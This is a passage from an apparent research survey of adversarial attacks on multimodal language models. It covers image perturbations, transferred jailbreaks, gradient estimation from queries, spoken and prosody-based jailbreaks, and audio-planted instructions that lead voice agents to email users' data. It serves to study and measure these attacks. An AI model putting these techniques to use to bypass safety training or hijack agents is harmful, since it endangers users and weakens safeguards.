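An experiment in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao et al., 2026) supports this. The paper's method, FRA-Attack, normally uses three versions of CLIP, a public encoder trained on pictures and captions. With only one version, its success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash.

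Using more surrogates helped a great deal here, although it did not help Schaeffer and colleagues unless the surrogates were closely related to the target. A possible reason, based on the toy model, is that encoders that have learned to recognize the same objects are related, so a direction that works against three of them has a good chance of working against a fourth.

### From Bard to Claude Opus 5

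Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, showed that images matched to a target picture on encoders such as CLIP could mislead MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. Dong and colleagues (2023) then attacked a closed chatbot in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* Yuan and colleagues later ran both methods on six closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 100 pairs of pictures, and neither method succeeded more than 1% of the time on any model.

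Later methods do more to avoid details that only the surrogates respond to. Many optimize the image through random crops, so that the attack doesn't depend on a single view. Wang and colleagues start with a coarse version of the target picture and gradually add detail. FRA-Attack filters the gradient to weaken the rapid pixel-to-pixel changes that tend to be specific to one encoder.

Other improvements use more of the encoder's output. Many encoders produce a vector for each patch and another that summarizes the whole picture, and older attacks matched only the summary. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces IAU-FOA, a method that also groups the patch vectors of each picture and matches similar groups. It uses five surrogate encoders and varies the image's brightness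 and color during optimization.

In a test on six closed models with 100 pairs of pictures, IAU-FOA succeeded 85.5% of the time. Removing the patch groups lowered the rate to 69.2%, and removing the variation in brightness and color lowered it to 67.5%. On the full set of 1,000 pairs, IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on the same six models, so the smaller set seems easier.

In August 2026, the researchers tested five newer closed models with the same 1,000 pairs. They compared IAU-FOA with two earlier methods, the better of which was MPCAttack:

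| Model | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| **Average** | **45.2%** | **66.7%** |

These are targeted attacks, which are harder than merely causing a mistake, because the description has to match a picture that the attacker chose.

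FRA-Attack works about as well on models that reason before answering. When Yuan and colleagues tested such versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the attack's success rate changed by less than 3 percentage points on each. They suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives, so its reasoning starts from false evidence.

Success depends on the size of the perturbation. The earlier figures all use a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. In a smaller test on three closed models, FRA-Attack's average success rate was 4.0% with a budget of 4, 28.3% with 8, 60.0% with 16 and 80.0% with 32. Yuan and colleagues consider 32 far too large to go unnoticed.

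### How similar is similar enough?

In these tests, the closed model describes both the perturbed photograph and the target picture, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Both papers usually set the threshold for success at 0.5. On the scale Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a score of 0.5 to 0.7 is for descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details, and a score near 1 is for descriptions with nearly the same meaning.

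Yuan and colleagues also report FRA-Attack's results at other thresholds:

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |

Across the nine closed models and reasoning variants in the study, the success rate at 0.9 ranged from 3.3% to 15.0%. The attack often changes the apparent subject of a picture but rarely reproduces the whole scene.

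A check that doesn't depend on similarity ratings gives the same impression. The researchers extracted up to three main nouns from the description of each target picture and looked for them in the description of the perturbed image. Across the three models in the table, at least one noun appeared in 73% to 92% of cases, but all the extracted nouns appeared in only 20% to 28%.

The right threshold depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a model to report a bicycle where there is a dog may need only the subject to match, so 0.5 is a reasonable threshold. An attacker who wants the model to read a particular sign or count the people in a scene needs much more precision.

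Accidental similarities don't seem to explain the scores on closed models, since the 2023 attacks scored 0% to 1% with the same judge and threshold. But on Google's open Gemma 3, the same attacks scored 9% to 16% and FRA-Attack only 28.0%, so some of FRA-Attack's score may have little to do with the perturbation.

### Why misdescription transfers and jailbreaks don't

IAU-FOA reached 66.7% on recent closed models, while Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't transfer images even between small open models, but the two attacks had different goals. Jia and colleagues asked the model to describe the picture in no more than 25 words, a harmless request it had no reason to refuse. Schaeffer and colleagues needed the model to answer harmful requests.

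The losses also lead to different kinds of image. Feature matching produces vectors close to those of an ordinary photograph, which any capable model can describe. When the loss targets a harmful reply, the optimizer can use any vectors that push one connector and language model toward that reply. Those vectors may not resemble those of any real picture, and another language model need not respond to them in the same way. This would explain why the jailbreak images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder.

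Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to make one image work with many requests, while the feature-matching attacks optimize a new image for each pair of pictures. Recent attacks use crops and other variations that the earlier study didn't. Some of the gap may therefore come from better methods, and measuring how much would require an experiment that changes only the goal.

An attacker could try to use feature matching as a jailbreak by choosing a target picture that already jailbreaks the model, such as a typographic attack. For this to work, the closed model would have to read the written request in an innocent-looking photograph. Gong and colleagues did something similar with FigStep, but they used the target model's own encoder. A transferred version would have to reproduce legible words, and the results at the 0.9 threshold suggest that such detail is usually lost. Yuan and colleagues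 also say their method isn't designed for images full of text.

Even if this worked, it would probably succeed no more often than the original typographic image, so it would mainly help a third party who wants to hide an instruction from the person uploading the picture.

### Claims of transferred jailbreaks

Several papers report using perturbed images to jailbreak models that the attackers couldn't inspect. As with BAP, it is often unclear how much the perturbation contributes to the jailbreak.

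Schaeffer and colleagues examined one such claim, by Niu and colleagues in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024). That paper counted any answer that didn't begin with a stock refusal as a success, so even nonsense could count. It also gave no success rates without the attack. Its rate of about 25% on LLaVA was roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues saw across their own models with no attack. When they gave LLaVA one of the paper's example requests without an image, it wrote almost the same harmful answer as in the paper.

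*Multi-Faceted Attack*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. The attack combines a harmful request wrapped in an innocent-looking task, an optimized string meant to fool content filters, and a perturbed image. The image is optimized so that its vectors, after passing through the connector, match those of a written instruction to ignore safety rules. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had considered and rejected a similar approach in 2023.

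The researchers optimized one image on MiniGPT-4's encoder and tested it on six open models. People judged the answers:

| Model | No attack | Image alone | Task wording alone | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (source of the encoder) | 32.5% | 90.0% | 72.5% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0% | 85.0% | 57.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15.0% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
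| NVLM-D-72B | 5.0% | 47.5% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 10.0% | 17.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| **Average** | **17.5%** | **59.6%** | **63.3%** | **72.9%** |

The averages include MiniGPT-4, whose encoder the researchers attacked directly. Without MiniGPT-4, the image alone averages 53.5%, compared with 14.5% with no attack and 61.5% for the task wording. That is far more transfer than Schaeffer and colleagues found.

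The loss may partly explain this, since it targets the encoder and connector rather than a reply. Related encoders may also have helped, since MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat all use versions of CLIP. But the table doesn't include results for an ordinary image, and attaching one can by itself change how often a model refuses. The effect also varies widely. On Llama 3.2, the image alone raised the success rate by only 7.5 percentage points, and the full attack did no better than the task wording.

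The full attack had an average success rate of about 52% on nine commercial models, again judged by people. Yang and colleagues don't report results for the image alone on any of them. They attribute a 44.3% success rate on nine unseen models to an image made on LLaVA-1.6, but the table they cite contains results for the full attack, including its text. The text could account for much of the success on closed models.

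The same table includes a more direct test of a perturbed image. For comparison, the researchers ran the attack by Qi and colleagues, which uses an optimized image. It succeeded 85% of the time on MiniGPT-4 but only 0% to 25% of the time on the nine commercial models, averaging about 12%. Even that average may overstate the image's effect, because there are no figures for the same requests without the image.

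In *Mosaic*, Lan, Shen and colleagues (2026) start from the problem Schaeffer and colleagues identified. They optimized jailbreak images on several surrogates and tested them on LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL. The images worked noticeably better when the surrogate came from the same family as the target. An attacker usually has no open model from the same family as a closed commercial one, so Mosaic combines several surrogates and optimizes the image through shifting crops.

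Mosaic also changes the text. In each round it randomly reshuffles the words of the harmful request, optimizes the image again and sends both to the closed model. A judge model scores the answer, and the attack keeps the best result from up to ten rounds. The attack thus combines transfer with repeated querying, and the text changes could account for much of its success, since Best-of-N jailbroke closed models with random changes to the text alone. The image that Mosaic perturbs is itself harmful, which may also affect the answer.

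Mosaic's overall success rate therefore isn't enough to show that a perturbation transferred. That would require comparing it with the success rate for the same shuffled requests and number of rounds, but with the unperturbed picture.

### Optimized text transfers better, but unevenly

Text optimized with GCG had a better record against closed models, as Zou and colleagues' results on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard showed. If Schaeffer and colleagues' conjecture about freedom is right, one reason is that an optimizer choosing only 20 or so tokens has less room to exploit the peculiarities of a few surrogates. The closed model also converts the string into tokens it was trained on, whereas a perturbed image can produce vectors unlike anything in its training.

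This advantage has limits. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade and colleagues disputed how widely such strings work. Transfer to GPT-5 had also weakened by May 2026.

Text attacks can transfer unevenly, as Yang and colleagues found when they tested content filters. They optimized strings on two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's filter model, to make filters label harmful requests as safe. The strings fooled the newer Llama Guard 3 every time on one set of requests, but only 5% of the time on another. These tests used filters rather than chatbots, but the results suggest that a single set of requests isn't enough to judge transfer.

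### Estimating gradients from answers

An attacker can avoid surrogates by measuring how the target's loss responds to changes in the image. The simplest way is to change one color value at a time and observe the loss, but even a small image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values.

A method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes every value at once. The attacker chooses a random list u that contains +1 or −1 for each color value. They then send two versions of the image, one with a small multiple of u added and one with it subtracted:

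ĝ = [L(x + cu) − L(x − cu)] / (2c) × u

Here c is the size of the change and ĝ is the estimated gradient. Each estimate takes two queries, however large the image is.

The three-pixel toy model shows how this works. Its score has slopes of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, and the example estimates these instead of the slopes of the loss because they stay constant. There are eight possible lists of signs, but reversing every sign gives the same estimate, so only four matter:

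| Random signs u | Measured slope along u | Estimated slopes |
|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 0.04 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 |
| +, +, − | −0.02 | −0.02, −0.02, 0.02 |
| +, −, + | 0.06 | 0.06, −0.06, 0.06 |
| +, −, − | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.02, −0.01, 0.03** |

The average is exactly right, but each individual estimate is wrong because each measurement mixes the effects of all the pixels, which only averaging separates. For example, the second row gives the first pixel the wrong sign, and the last row gives no information about direction.

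The problem grows with the size of the image. If all n slopes are about the same size, the typical error in each estimated slope is about √n times the slope itself, or about 388 times for an image with 150,528 color values. Averaging K estimates divides the error by √K, so reducing it to the size of the slope would take about 150,000 estimates, or 300,000 queries, for a single step.

An attacker doesn't need that much accuracy, because following even a poor estimate of the gradient lowers the loss slightly, though progress is slow. In the earlier example with 2.4 million color values, one step along the true gradient lowered the loss by about 2.4. A step of the same size along a random list of signs, in whichever direction helps, would typically lower it by about 0.0012, roughly 2,000 times less.

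An attacker can reduce the error by estimating fewer slopes at a time. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 color values, so the typical error falls from 388 times the slope to about 55 times. The attacker then has to update the patches one after another, as *Zer0-Jack* (2024) does. *Zer0-Jack* reports a 95% success rate on MiniGPT-4 and successful attacks on GPT-4o.

*ZO-SPSA* (January 2026) applies the two-query formula to jailbreaks and reports a success rate of 83.0% on InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both date from 2023, and Schaeffer and colleagues' survey of models lists no safety training for either, so these results are weak evidence of how vulnerable current models are. GPT-4o is a harder target, but it came out in 2024.

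As with SimBA, the attacker also needs a way to measure progress. If the goal is a target reply, the attacker must get the probability of each of its tokens from the service. Some services return no probabilities, and others return them only for the few most likely tokens. When a model is about to refuse, the first word of a compliant answer may not be among those tokens. These attacks therefore require gray-box access, although papers often call them black-box.

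Estimating the gradient from the model's text alone is difficult. If the model refuses two slightly different versions of an image, a judge that records only refusal or compliance gives both the same score, and the estimated gradient is zero. A judge that scores answers more finely might detect a difference, but chatbots choose their words partly at random, and this randomness can change the answer more than a slight change to the image does.

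Even with exact probabilities, the two queries in the example with 2.4 million values would typically differ in loss by only about 0.0025 if c is one step of color. A difference that small could be hidden by rounding in the probabilities or by small variations when the service runs the same input twice. A larger c makes the difference easier to measure, but the slopes may change over the larger distance.

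## Spoken requests and perturbed sound

An attacker can use sound in the same two ways as an image, by computing a perturbation or by speaking a request in a way that gets the model to comply. Some voice assistants pass the sound itself to the language model, while others pass only a transcript, and this difference affects what each method can achieve.

### From microphone to language model

A digital recording is a list of samples, numbers between −1 and 1 that track the air pressure at the microphone. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used 16,000 samples a second to attack Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba. At that rate, an attacker can adjust 64,000 numbers in a four-second clip and 160,000 in a ten-second clip, compared with 150,528 color values in a small image. Software usually shrinks a large image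 to a fixed size, but a longer recording gives the attacker more samples to change.

Software then converts the samples into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time. What happens next depends on the design:

| Design | What the language model receives | Does a gradient from the answer reach the samples? | Does a perturbation survive? |
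|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe first | Text | No, the transcript blocks it | Only as changed words |
| Continuous vectors | Vectors from an audio encoder | Yes, if the conversion software allows it | Yes |
| Discrete speech tokens | Entries from a codebook | Not directly, but an attacker can estimate it | Only if it changes which tokens the codebook selects |

In a transcribe-first system, an attacker can still compute gradients through the speech recognizer and make it write chosen words. But the language model then receives ordinary text, so the perturbation can achieve no more than a typed prompt. The transcript also omits the speaker's tone. Newer models mostly avoid this design because it discards information and adds delay, but companies still sell such systems. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test of voice systems, includes one from Deepgram that links a speech recognizer, GPT-4o and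 a speech synthesizer.

With continuous vectors, the gradient can in principle pass all the way back to the audio, because computing a spectrogram involves only smooth arithmetic. In practice, the released software often interrupts the gradient, as Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) found in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*. They chose four models where they could fix this by rewriting parts of the conversion code. The interruption therefore inconveniences an attacker who has the weights but does not protect the model.

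Discrete speech tokens pose the same problem as Chameleon's image codebook. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets around it with an attack called AudioHijack. Like the straight-through estimator that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used on images, the attack runs the model forward with the real tokens, but it computes gradients through a weighted mixture of tokens.

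Chen and colleagues tested AudioHijack on 13 open models, of which nine use continuous vectors, three use discrete tokens and one uses both. Discrete tokens alone don't stop the attack, but it worked less often on SpeechGPT, a discrete-token model. SpeechGPT wrote the chosen text 23% to 57% of the time, depending on the goal, while the average on the other models was above 91%. They attribute the difference to SpeechGPT's codebook, which has only 1,000 speech tokens, while the other two discrete-token models have more than 16,300 each. A small codebook leaves an optimizer fewer inputs to choose from, but three models are too few to rule out other causes.

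### Optimizing sound with the weights

Sadasivan and colleagues used gradient descent to create two or four seconds of noise that would make Qwen2-Audio write a short command, such as an instruction to delete the user's calendar events. All 12 combinations of command, length and amplitude limit worked in all ten runs, including those limited to 1% of the maximum amplitude. The model heard only the noise, with no user speaking, and it had to write the command but not carry it out. The test shows precise control over the output, but it did not require the model to break a safety rule.

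Krishnan and colleagues developed JAMA, a jailbreak method that optimizes a sound and a string of text together. At each step, PGD adjusts the sound, and GCG then tests token replacements with the adjusted sound attached. The harmful request stays in writing. They optimized each attack on eight requests and tested it on 480 others, using Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n.

JAMA succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as optimizing sound or text alone. The largest multiples come from attacks that rarely worked alone, since a twentyfold increase is possible only from a success rate of 5% or less. The range can't cover every comparison, because a string of 16 tokens worked 90.9% of the time on Qwen2-Audio without any sound, and that rate can rise by a factor of at most 1.1. The combination mattered most on Gemma 3n, which resisted text attacks almost completely and sound attacks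 nearly as well, but longer sounds combined with text succeeded.

The text-only attacks had no accompanying sound, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the perturbation from that of attaching any recording. Attaching a recording can itself have a large effect. When Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) attached silence or random noise to typed harmful questions in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, the success rate on one model varied by up to 32.58 percentage points.

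In the JAMA experiments, attacking through sound alone was consistently weaker than attacking through text alone, although continuous inputs should be easier to optimize. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the speech encoder dampens the perturbation. Another likely reason is that they limited changes to the sound to 0.001, a tenth of the smaller limit in the Qwen2-Audio noise attacks, while the text could contain any ordinary tokens. With a looser limit, the sound attack might be stronger than the text attack.

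Combining the two methods takes a lot of computing time because GCG has to process the recording again for every string it tests. Optimizing the text first and the sound afterward took between a sixth and a quarter of that time. The success rate was about 10 percentage points lower on average, and the gap shrank as the strings got longer.

### Misleading a model that can also see

A model that receives both video and sound could in principle use the video to correct for misleading sound. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this by perturbing only the sound. They optimized one perturbation to work across many clips and counted the attack as successful whenever it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

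On VideoLLaMA2, the most effective version of the attack combined six losses and succeeded on 96.0% of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 3.9%, far below what guessing would normally achieve, so the noise did more than hide useful sounds. The model's confidence in its answers also remained high. The attack succeeded 89.1% of the time with a loss that only pushed the audio encoder's vectors away from their original values, but just 10.3% of the time with one that directly lowered the probability of the right answer.

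The strongest perturbation had about four times the power of the original sound, a signal-to-noise ratio of −6.2 decibels. It was specialized, since its success rate fell to 13.8% on questions about musical performances.

Hussain and colleagues report little transfer between models, with success rates of 4.6% and 3.6% on two Qwen models. But they measured this with the loss that worked only 10.3% of the time on VideoLLaMA2 itself, so there was little success to transfer. The encoder attack gives somewhat better evidence of poor transfer, because it changed VideoLLaMA2's audio vectors much more than those of the Qwen models. All of these attacks target perception, so they don't show whether a perturbed soundtrack can make such a model answer a harmful request.

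### Playing a perturbation through the air

An attacker who can't supply a file may be able to play a sound near someone's device. The room then adds echoes and background noise, the loudspeaker and microphone distort some frequencies, and the recording may start at any moment. Each of these can change the samples more than the perturbation did.

Attackers prepare for this by optimizing one sound to work under many simulated conditions. Sadasivan and colleagues randomly shifted the sound in time, added noise and masked parts of the spectrogram. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) also simulated room echo, and reports over-the-air success rates of 70% to 100% on Qwen-Audio, depending on how much the attacker controlled. Success was much lower without the simulated echo, even with a larger perturbation budget. In tests on eight models from three meters away, 30% to 70% of attacks succeeded. These sounds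 were not designed to escape a listener's notice.

A spoken prompt needs none of this preparation. In the same study, a manually written role-play prompt worked about as well when played through the air as when the researchers sent the audio file directly. Speech models have to understand words in echoing rooms to be useful, so they still understand a prompt under conditions that can destroy a perturbation that depends on exact sample values.

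### Saying a harmful request aloud

The simplest audio jailbreak is to read a harmful question aloud. Yang and colleagues tested 350 questions on five models, with five tries at each. They used a speech synthesizer and accompanied each recording with a typed sentence asking for detailed steps. They also typed the questions, both with and without that extra wording:

| Model | Typed question | Typed question with extra wording | Spoken question with extra wording |
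|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.7% | 44.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.0% | 28.5% | 56.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | 32.8% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| SALMONN-13B | 45.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| **Average of the four open models** | **29.7%** | **51.7%** | **69.1%** |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

On the open models, the extra wording accounts for 22 points of the 39-percentage-point difference between the first and last columns. Speech accounts for the other 17, mostly on the two Qwen models. The SALMONN models are based on Vicuna, which had little safety training, so there was less protection for speech to bypass.

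Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nearly everything. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because Google trained it on several input types from the start, but Gemini also had a separate safety filter, and the test can't show which caused the refusals. The researchers then spelled out the harmful words letter by letter in the recording and added typed instructions to put them back together. This succeeded on 70.67% of a different set of requests. Like the attacks that split a request between text and image, it relies on the model to reconstruct the meaning. Typing the letters instead of speaking them would show how much the recording contributed.

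*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) reports a much smaller effect of speech. The researchers chose five open models that usually refused harmful requests and tested them on 520 requests in six languages, both typed and spoken. In English, the average success rate was 2.4% for text and 2.0% for speech. Speech succeeded more often than text in German (12.3% against 3.9%) and slightly more often in Italian and Spanish.

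Speech alone isn't a dependable jailbreak, even on the same model. Both studies included Qwen2-Audio and used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, but spoken English requests succeeded on 28% of individual tries in the earlier study and 1.9% in the later one. The request for detailed steps and the choice of questions probably explain much of this gap.

### Tone, accent and noise

The same text always reaches a language model as the same tokens, but a spoken sentence produces different vectors depending on the voice, pace, mood and room. A black-box attacker can therefore vary the input greatly without changing a word. An attacker limited to text has to misspell or rephrase the request, which may make it harder to understand. A filter that checks only the transcript receives the same words each time, and training the model to resist every kind of delivery would require examples of many of them. Systems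 that transcribe speech first are affected only if the delivery causes mistakes in the transcript.

To isolate the effect of delivery, Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, had a speech synthesizer read the same 95 harmful requests in the same voice but in different styles. With one try at each request, Qwen2-Audio answered 4 in a neutral tone, 38 in a panicked one, 35 in an angry one and 32 when the speech was fast. Adding emotional wording to neutral speech raised the number only from 4 to 11. This is strong evidence that tone affects whether this model answers harmful requests, although each style changes several features of the sound at once.

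The evidence for GPT-4o is weaker. The model answered 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%) in at least one of six deliveries, compared with 2.1% for a single neutral recording. But six independent tries that each succeed 2.1% of the time would produce at least one success on about 12% of requests. Most of the increase could therefore come from the extra tries.

Accent has a less consistent effect. Roh and colleagues found an average success rate of 2.5% with synthetic voices trained on accented English, such as Nigerian or Australian. The rate rose to 11.4% when they used voices built for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic, to read English text. Unusual synthetic speech seems to matter more than the accents of ordinary English speakers. This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization, since the models can understand the speech but their safety training probably included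 little like it.

Echo had a much larger effect. One simulated reverberation raised the average rate of unsafe answers across languages and models by 27.4 percentage points, to 33.6%. For German requests to Qwen2-Audio, the rate rose from 9.7% to 57.8%. The judge labeled only whether an answer was unsafe, so these figures may include answers to misheard requests. Even so, adding echo can change a model's behavior considerably, and it requires no knowledge of the model.

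### Success and cost on ten open models

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared several black-box attacks on the same ten open models and 100 harmful requests. The semantic attacks changed the words before a synthesizer spoke them. The acoustic attack varied the speaker and language, and the signal attack edited a finished recording, for example by changing its pitch or adding noise. The acoustic and signal attacks both used Best-of-N with 20 versions of each request, and succeeded if any version worked.

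| Attack | Tries per request | Average success rate | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 1 | 7.1% | 3.3 seconds |
| Semantic: spoken text jailbreak | 1 | 17.6% | 10.7 seconds |
| Semantic: role play | 1 | 37.6% | 11.9 seconds |
| Semantic: request among harmless tasks | 1 | 16.5% | 11.2 seconds |
| Acoustic: different speakers and languages | up to 20 | 45.8% | 74.8 seconds |
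| Signal: edited recordings | up to 20 | 22.3% | 58.5 seconds |

The times include preparing the audio, running the model and judging the answer. They depend on the researchers' hardware, but the ratios are informative. Role play achieved about four-fifths of the acoustic attack's success in less than a sixth of the time, with one try. Twenty role-play versions might have succeeded more often than the acoustic attack, but Feng and colleagues didn't test that.

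The acoustic attack also mixes the effect of sound with the effect of translation. Only 283 of its 2,000 recordings were in English, and an attacker can translate written requests too. The signal attack kept the original English words, so it gives a cleaner measure of what sound adds. Its rise from 7.1% to 22.3% can't come from random variation between repeated attempts, because the researchers set the models to choose the most likely token every time.

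Success rates differed widely between models. On Audio Flamingo 3, role play succeeded 5% of the time and edited recordings succeeded 62% of the time. On Qwen3-Omni, the figures were 45% and 1%. Edited recordings beat role play on seven of the ten models, but role play did better on the two largest, Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral-Small. Larger models may follow a fictional scenario more readily, although two examples are weak evidence.

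### Instructions hidden from the user

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2023 that a third party could use a perturbed recording to plant an instruction. AudioHijack makes this attack more practical by optimizing the recording for 100 possible user instructions, so that it also works with instructions the attacker hasn't seen, and by shaping the perturbation to resemble natural room echo. Its average success rate on new instructions was 79% to 96% across six goals, including false information and misuse of software tools.

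Chen and colleagues also used audio prepared on their own machines to make commercial voice agents from Mistral and Microsoft take unauthorized actions, such as emailing a user's information to the attacker. Both companies release open models closely related to their services, and the researchers got the gradients they needed from these models.

A third party can also hide an ordinary spoken instruction, without gradients. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, overlaid such instructions on a user's speech in ten disguises, including distortion, foreign languages and ultrasound. They tested 11 models in a simulated environment with software tools:

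| Model | Carries out the user's instruction, no attack | Carries out the user's instruction, under attack | Follows the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% | 41.0% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 34.6% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o audio | 83.0% | 29.3% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 10.1% | 27.0% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that models that understand audio better are more vulnerable. Flash-Lite's results fit this, since it often failed to follow even the user's instructions. But Qwen3-Omni-Flash followed ordinary instructions as well as Gemini 3 Pro and followed far fewer planted ones, so vulnerability doesn't simply increase with ability.

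Success also varies with the disguise. Across all 11 models, instructions in a foreign language succeeded 72.4% of the time and whispered ones only 5.8%. In physical tests at half a meter, average success across the ten disguises fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it pointed sideways. Foreign-language instructions worked in 10 of 12 cases at distances of two to five meters.

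The researchers also tried the attacks on a commercial phone with 20 volunteers. Ultrasonic instructions succeeded about 60% of the time and few people noticed them, but producing them required a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker. When the instructions were in a dialect or foreign language, people often noticed a voice but didn't understand it.

### Which attacks gain more from sound

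For an attacker who sees only a model's answers, sound mainly makes prompt attacks stronger. The attacker can deliver the same words in new ways, and those words can work on closed models and in a noisy room. Prompts can even cause errors of perception. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), misleading cues about absent sounds fooled Qwen2.5-Omni 28.3% of the time when given as text and 94.6% when given as audio. In another example, a speaker on the recording wonders whether a car horn just sounded, and Gemini 3 Pro then describes a horn that isn't there.

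Gradient-optimized text has transferred to some closed chatbots, but it is much less useful in speech because, according to *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), the strings become unintelligible when spoken. The paper's attack instead sends intelligible prompts at near-ultrasonic frequencies, and it worked on both commercial and open models.

Perturbed sound is most useful to a third party who has the weights of the target or a closely related model and wants the victim to hear nothing suspicious. The attacks on the Mistral and Microsoft agents are the best evidence that such attacks threaten real products.

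Tests on closed models mostly involve older systems such as GPT-4o. None of these studies covers OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 2, released in May 2026, or Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, released in March. The ranking of prompts above perturbations is also indirect, because Feng and colleagues left gradient attacks out of their comparison. A direct test would run both kinds of attack on the same closed model, with the same spoken requests and number of tries.

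## Video inputs

An attacker can perturb many frames of a video or spread a request over its duration. Researchers have studied attacks on video much less than attacks on still images, and only 4 works in Jain and colleagues' survey specifically target video.

### From clip to tokens

Software usually picks frames from a video at regular intervals, and many models then shrink the set of vectors that the encoder produces. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. Video-ChatGPT, an early open model, averages its vectors over time, while Chat-UniVi groups frames into events. Some models also process the soundtrack. Video-LLaMA, for example, has a separate audio encoder.

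The longest videos in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) last ten seconds at 16 frames a second, or 160 frames. If each frame measures 224 × 224 pixels, such a video has 8.0 million pixels and 24.1 million color values. Kang and colleagues had their models read four frames a second, which keeps 40 frames and 6.0 million color values. Video-LLaMA read at most eight frames in Huang and colleagues' tests, so it would keep 1.2 million color values.

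Even 40 frames make a long input for a language model. If each frame became 256 vectors, as an image does in Gemma 3, the clip would take up 10,240 positions.

An attacker who doesn't know which frames the model will sample wastes most of the perturbation:

| | Model reads 40 frames | Model reads 8 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the perturbation discarded, on average | 75% | 95% |
| Perturbed frames the model reads if the attacker changes all 160 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 |
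| Perturbed frames the model reads if the attacker changes 32 at random | 8 of 40, on average | 1.6 of 8, on average |

Reading only some of a video's frames doesn't weaken an attack that perturbs the whole clip, because every frame the model reads is still perturbed. It can weaken an attack that changes only some frames to be harder to notice. If the attacker perturbs 32 random frames and the model reads eight, there is a 16% chance that the model reads no perturbed frames.

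### Changing only the frames that move

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) used optical flow, a measure of how much the picture moves from one frame to the next, to choose which frames to perturb in *FMM-Attack*. They reasoned that frames with more movement carry more of the information needed to answer a question.

The attackers had the weights of Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat, another early open model. They used PGD with a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale to push the vectors from the video encoder and from the language model's last layer away from their original values. This is a perception attack because the goal was a wrong or garbled answer to a harmless question.

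Perturbing every frame reduced Video-ChatGPT's accuracy on one set of questions from 33% to 13%, as judged by GPT-4, and VideoChat's from 28% to 6%. Random noise did not reduce either model's accuracy, but a black video reduced it to 17% and 10%, respectively. The perturbation lowered accuracy slightly more than the black video did, though it changed the frames far less. It also made the models write strings of repeated characters, which the black video did not.

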